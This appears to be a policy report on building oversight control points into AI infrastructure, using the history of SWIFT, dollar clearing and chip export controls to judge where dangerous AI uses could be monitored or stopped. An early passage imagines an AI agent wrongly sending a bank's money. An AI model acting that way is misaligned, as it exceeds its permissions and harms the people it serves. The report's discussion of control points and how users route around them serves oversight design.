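# Building Oversight Chokepoints into AI Infrastructure Before Dependence Sets In

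## What a chokepoint is and what AI systems run on

An oversight chokepoint is a control point deliberately built into AI infrastructure to detect or stop dangerous uses of AI. The idea comes from international politics. Companies built payment messaging, dollar clearing (the settling of dollar payments between banks) and chip supply chains for efficiency, but governments have since used them to exert pressure. Nearly everyone came to rely on a few hubs, and the states with authority over those hubs found they could watch what passed through or shut a rival out. AI infrastructure is younger and still changing fast, so there may be time to decide in advance where to put control points and what limits to place on whoever controls them.

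Suppose a bank screens loans, a hospital reads scans, and a ministry drafts benefit decisions, each with a different AI service, and all three services depend on the same two or three companies. Then an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf) starts sending the bank's money where it should not, or a stranger uses the same underlying model to plan a cyberattack. Somebody has to notice and be able to stop it, preferably without switching off the hospital's service. Who should that be, and should the ability exist before anyone needs it?

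*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, puts the combined share of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft at 70 to 80 per cent of revenue in the British cloud market. Finance, health care, telecommunications and core government services already run on computers rented in that market.

A control point is any place in a system where someone can observe, permit, limit or stop what passes through. A chokepoint is a hub that many users depend on and cannot easily avoid, so losing access to it does serious harm. A locked door is a control point, but it is a chokepoint only if the building has no other easy way in. The holder is the government, company or other body that can control what passes through.

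### How networks produce chokepoints

The standard account of chokepoints is *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, which starts from network theory. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and ties, the connections that carry money, goods or information between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In large networks, a handful of nodes, called hubs, tend to have a very high degree, while most nodes have a low one.

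Several mechanisms contribute to this. Under preferential attachment, a newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and this advantage compounds as the network grows. Network effects make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. Others also connect to a hub to learn from it, because it has more information about what is going on than anyone else does. Once a hub is established, even a challenger with a better product has to persuade many users to move at the same time. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew this way, although its founders did not intend it to.

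Even the internet, which its designers meant to have no centre, developed chokepoints. According to Farrell and Newman, 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 undersea cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables off the coast of Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

A state with authority over a hub has two separate powers. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else, is the information the state gains from what flows through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the power it gains from being able to deny access. Farrell and Newman call the use of either power against those who depend on the hub "weaponized interdependence".

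Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs domestic institutions that can use it, including agencies with the right powers and laws that compel the right companies. This condition largely explains why a state can have one of the two effects without the other. American law let the government compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners, and American intelligence agencies collected on a huge scale. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. But the government had no comparable legal means of ordering those companies to cut another country off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better anyway. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but European financial regulation was so fragmented that the European Union could control it only when member states agreed unanimously.

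Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from two older ideas of economic power. A country with a large market can threaten to close it, and a country that is another's only supplier of some good can threaten to stop selling. Both threats work between trading partners, but control of a hub reaches further. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. These firms were exposed because their payments depended on a financial network with America near its centre.

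Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who founded the study of interdependence in international relations, expected networks to grow several hubs and become more even as others filled the gaps. Finance and the internet instead became more concentrated, at least up to 2019, but those are only two cases, and Farrell and Newman describe them as a plausibility probe. They also name markets where their theory should fail, such as oil, which has many sellers and a liquid world market and so can't be blocked at a single point. Countries with few ties to a network have less to lose from exclusion, and every use of a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to build a way around it. Whether AI will become concentrated like payment messaging or dispersed like oil is an open empirical question, and the answer could differ across the industry.

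### What changes when someone designs the hub

An accidental hub creates power before there are rules to limit it, and the rules may never come. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND, which drew on the communications networks running through the country. Government lawyers eventually found it illegal, and other programmes soon replaced it. Reforms that partly limited official access to Americans' data followed only after Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance in 2013.

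A designer can reverse that order. They can write down a narrow purpose, such as stopping help with biological weapons, that excludes uses like winning a trade dispute. The holder need not be the government of the country where the hub is located, and two bodies could each hold half of the authority. A legislature can establish the legal basis and a right of appeal before the first emergency. Some limits can be built into the equipment, so that a holder can confirm which country a chip is in without learning what it is computing.

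This power can still do harm, because a mechanism that can suspend a terrorist's account can also suspend a newspaper's. Abuse means using a control point for purposes other than those that justified it. Capture means that its holder serves a firm, faction or outsider instead of its mandate. Farrell and Newman observe that domestic groups often resist new state capacities because they fear the government will use them domestically. It seems sensible to design with that fear in mind, since the same engineering makes a control point effective for both oversight and coercion.

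A designer also cannot make people depend on the hub. Anyone can build controls into a hub, but whether users can avoid them by going elsewhere depends on the market.

### Four tests of a good control point

Four properties determine how effective a control point can be. The first is concentration, because an overseer can deal with three firms far more easily than with three thousand. The second is visibility, which is whether the operator can tell a dangerous use from an ordinary one. The third is the ability to exclude, which is whether the operator can stop a dangerous use once it has seen it. The fourth is a lack of substitutes, because users who can go elsewhere will. Visibility and the ability to exclude correspond to the panopticon and chokepoint effects, respectively. Concentration and the lack of substitutes overlap with what Sim and colleagues call exposure, which they judge by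 concentration of supply, substitutability, switching costs and time to replace.

The high scores on concentration and substitutes that make a hub useful for oversight also make its misuse so damaging.

### The AI deployment stack

An AI service runs on a stack of layers, each dependent on the one beneath. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) starts the stack at minerals and energy and concludes that almost no country could own all of it. The layers from chips upward matter most for oversight.

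| Layer | What its operator can observe | What its operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Who buys, how many, and the delivery address | New sales, repairs and support |
| Data centres | Size, power use and tenants | Everything in the building |
| Cloud services | Who rents, how much and for how long | One customer's account |
| Hosted models | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts | One answer, one account or the whole model |
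| Applications and agents | Payments, messages and changes to records | One action, or an agent's permissions |

An overseer would see more at higher layers, but would usually have to deal with more firms there.

**Chips.** Chip production is extremely concentrated. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. According to Sim and colleagues, it sells only about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, starting at around $220 million each, and its rivals Nikon and Canon have stopped competing. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the market for manufacturing chips to other firms' designs in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 per cent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures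 include phone chips and older chips, so TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher.

Chip design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25 per cent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. The other very large cloud and internet companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

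Chip supply is concentrated and chips lack substitutes, but suppliers have little visibility into how chips are used. ASML knows where its machines are but learns nothing from them about what a finished chip will do. Refusing a new order also does not disable the chips a seller has already delivered. Attestation, in which a device signs a cryptographic statement about its identity, software or activity, could improve visibility if manufacturers built it in.

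**Data centres.** The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and it excludes chips smuggled into China. It also assigns chips to companies, not countries. This matters for Farrell and Newman's jurisdiction condition because an American company may put its data centre in the Gulf or Malaysia, and two governments could then claim authority over it.

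A data centre is an imprecise place to intervene. Its operator can see that a tenant is drawing a lot of power and can cut that power, but doing so could also disrupt other tenants, such as a hospital that keeps its records there.

**Cloud services.** Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour, and they know who is paying. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI. By the third quarter, Google's share had risen three percentage points in a year and Amazon's had fallen three, and Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

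This layer is attractive for oversight because AI developers are cloud customers too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A cloud company could therefore, in principle, cut off a bank, the AI service the bank uses, or the developer of the model behind that service. A developer that rents from several providers is harder to cut off, but ordinary customers are much less mobile. Sim and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch provider in a given year.

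A cloud company can see that a customer has rented ten thousand chips for a month. But it may not be able, or allowed, to check whether the customer is using them to simulate protein folding or to train a model to break into networks.

**Models.** A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every request and answer passes through them. No other party in the stack sees as much of what users are trying to do or can control it as finely. The provider can decline a single request or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 on the US government's orders.

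How concentrated is this layer? Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and then computed a Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If $s_i$ is company $i$'s share of the relationships, the index is

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

and its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result. For computing hardware the index was 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies, although 740 appeared in the data. For models it was 0.036, or about 28 equal companies out of 1,204.

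These numbers count documented relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would show more concentration. Their search also started from a list of 36 model developers, which may partly explain the result of 28. They conclude that concentration is rising, and the share held by the top tenth of companies has gone up since late 2023. But the reciprocal of the index has also risen, which suggests that more companies now have comparable weight. The safest reading is that a few firms dominate and that the trend is unclear.

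Hosted models are weak chokepoints because customers have substitutes. Sim and colleagues find the frontier extremely concentrated but rate dependence on any one model as only moderate, because services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock let customers switch models through a single interface. Customers can also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released, and a copy on a private machine sends no usage data to anyone. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) reports that downloads of Chinese models on the sharing platform Hugging Face overtook downloads of American ones in 2025, and describes Chinese open models as performing close to the leading proprietary ones at a fraction of the cost.

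For most work, then, a user can go elsewhere if one provider turns them away. A hosted model is a strong control point mainly for tasks that only the newest systems can do, and for each task only until an open-weight model can do it too. Someone who switches to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, so control then depends on the cloud companies and chipmakers.

**Applications and agents.** At this layer, AI directly affects the world. A hospital's software supplier can see that an agent has changed a prescription, which a chipmaker cannot, and can revoke that one permission without shutting down anything else. Cen and colleagues did not measure concentration at this layer, but an overseer would presumably have to monitor a long and changing list of firms, many of them small. It may be easier to monitor the hubs that agents have to go through when they act, such as banks and payment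 networks.

Governments are mostly customers in the stack. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit as suppliers, and TSMC was at the top, while American federal agencies and the US military were close to the bottom. A government may have the legal authority to order a provider to cut off a model that its own offices use to operate.

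## SWIFT and dollar clearing as control points

Governments have monitored and blocked international payments through shared hubs since 2001, so control points have a much longer record in finance than in AI. Most cross-border dollar payments depend on two separate systems: SWIFT, which carries messages between banks, and dollar clearing, which moves the money. Cutting a country off from SWIFT therefore does not by itself stop its money from moving.

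### One payment through two systems

Suppose a Turkish furniture maker owes a Brazilian timber exporter $200,000. Neither company's bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so neither bank can move dollars directly. Each instead keeps its dollars in a correspondent account at a New York bank, known as its correspondent.

The Turkish bank debits its customer and sends a SWIFT message telling its correspondent to pay the exporter's bank. The correspondent deducts $200,000 from the Turkish bank's account and must then get the money to the Brazilian bank's correspondent. It can use Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system that settles each payment individually and irrevocably. Or it can use CHIPS, a private system run by large banks, which offsets payments against each other so that its members need less cash to settle them. (If both foreign banks use the same New York bank,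 that bank adjusts two balances in its own books.) The Brazilian bank's correspondent credits the Brazilian bank's account and notifies it through SWIFT, and the Brazilian bank pays the exporter.

SWIFT is a better place than dollar clearing to monitor payments. Its records contain the names, addresses and account numbers of senders and receivers, according to *Treasury's Terrorist Finance Program's Access to Information* (Elsea and Murphy, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress. They also cover payments in other currencies that never pass through an American bank. But SWIFT is a crude way to stop a payment. Disconnecting a bank ends all of its SWIFT messages and leaves its money untouched. When SWIFT announced its first disconnections in 2012, it noted that it had no control over the underlying transactions. A disconnected bank can still telephone payment instructions to its correspondent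 bank, if that bank is willing to act on them.

The New York correspondent banks see only dollar payments, but they have more control over them. They can hold or reject a single payment, freeze a balance or close an account, and US law binds them directly. The banks that use Fedwire and CHIPS must already check the payments they send and receive, so the US government enforces its sanctions mainly through those banks.

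### How banks built a hub to avoid depending on one

In the early 1970s, banks sent international instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to the rest of the industry. Its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. According to Farrell and Newman, a group of European and American banks responded in 1973 by founding SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its users. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

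SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. For much of that decade, it was unclear whether it would survive. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Swift's *Annual review 2024* reports more than 11,500 institutions and more than 13.4 billion messages that year. Traffic had doubled in eight years while membership hardly changed, which suggests that nearly every institution that might join already had. Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports that traffic grew by a double-digit percentage again in 2025, with a record 68 million messages on one day.

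Competition law helped entrench SWIFT as the hub. SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, for its banking business because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to grant access more as a public utility would. SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules, and the Commission suspended its case. The change was fair to La Poste, but it also brought in more institutions that could later be harmed by losing access.

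SWIFT is a cooperative that answers to its member banks and is overseen by central banks. According to SWIFT, its wider oversight forum at one time included the central banks of China, India, Russia and Turkey. Russia's seat did not give it a veto over sanctions. SWIFT says it has no authority to decide on sanctions. As a Belgian company, it must follow EU regulations, and it says it can't choose which country's sanctions to follow.

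### Reading the messages

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. Lenny Schrank, a former chief executive of SWIFT, later recalled this as the moment when SWIFT "first began to think the unthinkable", that it might have data authorities would want. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the sending and receiving banks. It kept this position for most of the 1990s.

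After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury stopped asking SWIFT for its records and subpoenaed them instead. It could do this because SWIFT kept a full copy at a data centre in Virginia, under US jurisdiction. The Treasury called the operation the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and kept it secret.

American law did little to limit the Treasury's access to SWIFT's records. Elsea and Murphy trace the Treasury's authority to an order that President Bush issued on 23 September 2001, under a statute that gives presidents broad powers over financial transactions once they declare an emergency. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that the Constitution does not protect financial records a customer has given to someone else. Congress had passed a financial privacy law, but it applies mainly to institutions that take deposits, and SWIFT does not take deposits.

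SWIFT did negotiate limits on how the Treasury could use its data. According to a summary of the affair (Swift, 2007), the Treasury could search only for people or organisations with an identified link to terrorism, not for tax evasion or ordinary money laundering, and had to record every search. SWIFT's own auditors reviewed each query on site, and outside auditors checked the arrangement as a whole. These were serious safeguards, and SWIFT obtained them without any legislature requiring them. But it told only its board and the central banks that oversaw it, not the member banks whose customers' data it was handing over.

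Three American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Within a week the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting the programme and condemning the disclosure. European privacy authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken EU data protection law. SWIFT disputed this, and a Belgian prosecutor decided not to take it to court. SWIFT emphasised that nobody had produced evidence of abuse. That may well be right, but SWIFT was defending itself, and hardly anyone outside the arrangement could have looked for such evidence before the newspapers published.

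### The 2010 agreement and its inspectors

Europe gained real leverage over the programme when SWIFT changed where it stored its data. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept copies of the relevant messages on servers in both Europe and the United States. On 1 January 2010 it switched to separate European and American zones, so the Treasury could no longer get everything it wanted from the server in Virginia and needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected the first version but accepted a revised one that July. The agreement took effect on 1 August, almost nine years after the programme began.

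The agreement works in stages:

1. The Treasury sends a request, usually once a month, that specifies types of message and regions of the world. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible.
2. If Europol approves, SWIFT delivers the data in bulk to a Treasury database that is not connected to any other.
3. A Treasury analyst who wants to search the database has to enter the reason for linking the target to terrorism.
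4. Overseers, some appointed by SWIFT and one by the European Commission, can watch searches as they happen and block them.
5. The Treasury deletes messages that no search has extracted within five years.

Europol's data protection watchdog examined the first four American requests and found them nearly identical and too abstract for Europol to verify. American officials had given some of the justification orally to certain Europol staff, and the watchdog could not find out what they had said. The European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011), a press release on the hearing that followed, quotes one member comparing Europol's role to "putting the fox in charge of the chicken coop". Europol receives intelligence from the programme, so it had a reason to keep the data flowing.

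Yet the EU delegation of the joint review team, which examined the same six months, concluded that all the relevant elements of the agreement had been properly implemented. The watchdog's finding is more informative about Europol's check, because a request can pass through every required step even if the official at one of them lacks the information to refuse it.

At its next inspection, the watchdog noted that Europol did not know how much data SWIFT actually transferred, according to *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch. At a later inspection, it found a "clear tension" between narrow requests and a programme that by its nature transfers data massively and regularly, as quoted in Statewatch's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*. Europol's checks seem to have improved since. In 2019 the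 EU's data protection supervisor judged that Europol generally verified requests well, though he made eight recommendations, according to *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement* in the legal journal eucrim.

In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had been accessing payment messages directly, outside the programme. The Commission declined to seek a suspension because it had no evidence of illegal access, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will not call for TFTP suspension* (2013). Two weeks later, members of the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for one anyway, in the *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013). The agreement stayed in force. Parliament had been able to withhold its consent before the agreement began, but afterwards it could only ask the Commission to act.

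The fullest public figures come from the sixth joint review, which covers December 2018 to November 2021. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches in that period. The overseers checked every search within a working day, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) because the search terms were too broad. The low block rate could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient.

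The review team also examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if one search in ten had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would have come up clean about 12 per cent of the time:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The sample could rule out widespread misuse but not occasional misuse, which is arguably more likely when analysts know someone is checking.

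The Treasury still would not disclose how much data it received, arguing that terrorists could work out which regions and message types to avoid. In September 2020 it discovered that it had accidentally kept old data during a storage migration, although analysts couldn't search that copy and the Treasury deleted it a week later. A more persistent problem was that messages an analyst opened for a few seconds and then closed counted as "extracted", so the five-year limit did not apply to them. The reviewers received no assurance that these messages would ever be deleted, though the Treasury was working on a software fix.

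Meanwhile, European authorities had become major users of the programme. They made 15 requests for searches in the agreement's first six months and 508 in the three years covered by the sixth review, and nearly half of all leads went to Europol. The European Commission describes cases in which those leads helped investigators map terrorist networks. There's no reason to doubt these accounts, but they are selected successes and don't show what investigators would have found without the data. The cases do help explain why European governments lost interest in challenging the programme. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of it, provided the Americans shared the results.

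### Disconnecting banks

The campaign to cut off Iran's banks began with a private group, United Against Nuclear Iran, led by former American diplomats. In January 2012 it wrote to SWIFT, accusing it of helping Iran finance nuclear weapons and terrorism. The next month a US Senate committee approved language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them on 17 March. Its chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

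FOW (2022), a financial trade publication, states that Iran lost almost half of its oil export revenue and 30 per cent of its foreign trade, but it attributes those losses to a package of sanctions that included the disconnection from SWIFT. In the same year as the disconnection, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran would have lost a great deal of oil revenue even if its banks had all stayed connected, so these figures are at best an upper limit on the losses caused by the disconnection.

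Iran's conduct in the nuclear talks is better evidence that being disconnected from SWIFT hurt it. Farrell and Newman report that reversing the disconnection was a top priority for Iran's negotiators, and the 2015 deal did reverse it. However, the remark Farrell and Newman quote from the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, refers to sanctions in general.

In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened to restore the SWIFT restrictions, while the European Union wanted to keep the deal alive and resisted. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that describes itself as bound to follow EU rules, and no EU regulation now required it to disconnect the Iranian banks covered by the American demand. It still disconnected key Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

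The 2018 case casts doubt on the idea that using SWIFT as a control point requires both American and European agreement. Farrell and Newman had thought the United States might struggle to act alone against concerted European opposition, but an American threat was enough because SWIFT and the banks that own it had too much to lose in the United States.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought the two sides back together. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called disconnection a "financial nuclear weapon" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022), but the governments used it selectively. On 12 March, Swift disconnected seven Russian entities and their Russian subsidiaries under an EU regulation adopted eleven days earlier (Swift, 2022). The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled European payments for Russian gas. Disconnecting Gazprombank would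 have put at risk the gas Europe used for heating.

The selective list also makes the effect on Russia hard to measure, because customers of a disconnected bank could move to one that was still connected. In the same weeks, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves and imposed direct sanctions on several large banks, so a fall in trade or payments could have come from any of these measures. The available evidence suggests that disconnection is costly and disruptive, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of the other measures.

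### Why foreign banks obey American sanctions

The American threat worked in 2018 largely because banks depend on correspondent accounts in New York. A bank that loses them can still lend in its own currency, but it can no longer reliably pay for a customer's oil or collect a customer's export earnings in dollars. A large international bank could lose much of its corporate business as a result.

Congress expanded the government's powers over these accounts after September 2001. As Elsea and Murphy explain, the Treasury can designate a foreign bank as a serious money-laundering concern and impose measures on its American counterparts, ranging from extra record-keeping to a ban on transactions. The law also lets the government seize money in the United States in place of money it can't reach abroad. If a suspect keeps $1 million in a foreign bank that has an account in New York, for example,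 the government can seize $1 million from that account, and the bank has to settle the loss with its customer.

Primary sanctions apply to people and payments within American jurisdiction, including dollar payments between two foreigners that pass through New York. Secondary sanctions, such as many of those on Iran in 2018, threaten foreigners whose deals have no American connection. The usual threat to a bank is the loss of its correspondent accounts.

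The bank's calculation is lopsided. Say that serving an Iranian client would earn it $20 million a year, while access to dollars is worth $5 billion. Dropping the client makes sense as soon as the chance of losing access exceeds

$$\frac{20\text{ million}}{5\text{ billion}} = 0.4\%.$$

When the threat of US punishment is believable, banks do most of the enforcement themselves and often refuse lawful business too. The United States therefore doesn't have to punish many of them.

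In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Its staff had concealed the clients' involvement, partly by leaving their names out of payment messages. The bank paid about $8.9 billion, and New York's financial regulator suspended some of its business lines from clearing dollars through New York for a year. The case concerned primary sanctions, because the payments had passed through the United States, but it showed every foreign bank that the regulator was prepared to suspend dollar clearing, even for one of Europe's largest banks.

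The suspension was partial, presumably because a complete one could have brought down a bank that many others depended on. A chokepoint's full force may be too dangerous to use, and its holder may not know in advance how strong it is. According to Drezner in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions as counterproductive and were later surprised by their potency. The Trump administration nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE without expecting or intending to.

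### How far the alternatives have got

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is the most substantial alternative. It opened in 2015 to clear and settle payments in yuan, so it is more like the American system CHIPS than SWIFT, although journalists often call it China's SWIFT. In 2024 it processed about 8.2 million payments worth 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion), more than 40 per cent up by value on the previous year. CHIPS handles around $1.8 trillion a day, so it takes under three weeks to match CIPS's 2024 total.

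CIPS can carry its own messages, but many foreign banks reach it through a Chinese bank that they contact over SWIFT, the system CIPS might replace. Such a yuan payment avoids New York but leaves a record in SWIFT's data. For a country worried about American sanctions, that is still a considerable improvement, because the correspondent account is a stronger control point than SWIFT.

Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians first suggested disconnecting its banks from SWIFT. It works well enough inside Russia, where the central bank can tell banks to use it. A foreign bank that joins has to consider how its American correspondent bank will react.

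A new payment channel achieves little if its users still need dollars, as Europe's attempt to build one shows. In 2018 the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels insulated from American pressure, and the following year France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran. It matched exporters with importers so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The mechanism was workable, but large companies had American business to protect, and using INSTEX would have drawn attention to them.

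So far, erosion has been real but narrow. The countries with the most reason to leave can move part of their business elsewhere, and Chinese trade gives CIPS a base that INSTEX never had. SWIFT's traffic has kept growing, but it may still be slowly losing the most politically sensitive payments, which are the ones that whoever holds the control point would most want to see.

### Rules that came after the power

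The Treasury used SWIFT's data for almost five years before the public found out and almost nine before a treaty governed it. By then it had a working programme, a list of successes and allies who wanted the leads. The negotiators could add overseers and a deletion deadline, but they could not realistically question whether bulk transfers should happen at all. The treaty covers only the data. Europe and the United States have no equivalent agreement on when they may disconnect a bank, who has to consent, or how long a disconnection can last.

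Splitting authority between the United States and Europe restrained the use of SWIFT only when the two disagreed, and sometimes not even then. In 2012 and 2022 both wanted the same banks disconnected, so neither restrained the other. In 2010 the European Parliament was able to win concessions because the data had moved to Europe and the US Treasury had no equally good lawful way to get it. In 2018 Europe objected again but lost, because the United States could threaten SWIFT and its member banks directly. Anyone who designs an oversight chokepoint that requires two parties' approval has to check whether either party can pressure the operator by some other route, because that party could then act without the other's consent.

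Banks joined SWIFT for decades without worrying much about surveillance or sanctions, an advantage that a deliberately designed chokepoint would also lack. Drezner suggests that such a powerful hub may not have been able to form otherwise. He notes that countries have been warier of networks run by states, such as Russia's gas pipelines, than of those built by private firms. People who know from the start that someone can watch or disconnect them will ask who that is and what prevents them from abusing that power, and they can still choose another system if they don't like the answer.

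## Export controls on the chip supply chain

The United States has used the AI chip supply chain as a control point since 2020, mainly against China. Chips have proved harder to control than dollars, partly because a delivered chip, unlike a correspondent account, keeps working after its supplier cuts off the owner.

### Why so few companies can make an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors with design software, a market that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate. Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the finest layers onto silicon with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the other machines, which deposit, etch and inspect the layers.

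The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Without this memory, an AI chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC usually joins the memory and processor in one package, and a server maker then builds the packages into computers.

A newcomer at any of these steps needs years of know-how as well as money. ASML and its partners worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography for roughly two decades before chipmakers used it for mass production in 2019. A rival would have to repeat much of that work and then find a manufacturer willing to risk equipping a factory with an unproven machine.

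### How American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the country imposing it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over some items made abroad. The item must be made with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with them, and it must be going to a country or customer that the rule names.

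Suppose a Chinese company orders an AI chip from TSMC. Neither company is American, and the chip never enters the United States. But TSMC's factory contains American machines, which meets the first condition. If the chip is powerful enough, selling it to a Chinese buyer meets the second. TSMC then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department.

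TSMC complies with American export controls because it would lose far more without American machines, spare parts and engineers than by refusing one customer. Foreign banks obey American sanctions for much the same reason. However, BIS has no equivalent of the New York banks that see every dollar payment, and relies on manufacturers to find out who their customers really are.

Export controls sometimes fail. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a silicon die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The order had apparently come through another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that there were more than two million such dies. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted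 AI chip unless a trusted party shows otherwise.

### From one company to a whole country

BIS first used the rule this way against a single company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. It extended the rule to chips made for Huawei in May 2020 and closed the remaining gaps that August. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling its budget phone brand. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The processor was about two generations behind TSMC's best, but it surprised many people in Washington.

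In October 2022 BIS extended the controls to China as a whole. The new rules covered powerful AI chips, the machines for making advanced chips, and Americans who helped Chinese factories make them. To decide which chips were too powerful, BIS used a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, just above the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

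| Nvidia chip | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H20 shows that the effect of an export control depends on what the regulator measures. The chip is poor for training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them, which now takes a great deal of the industry's computing power. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself.

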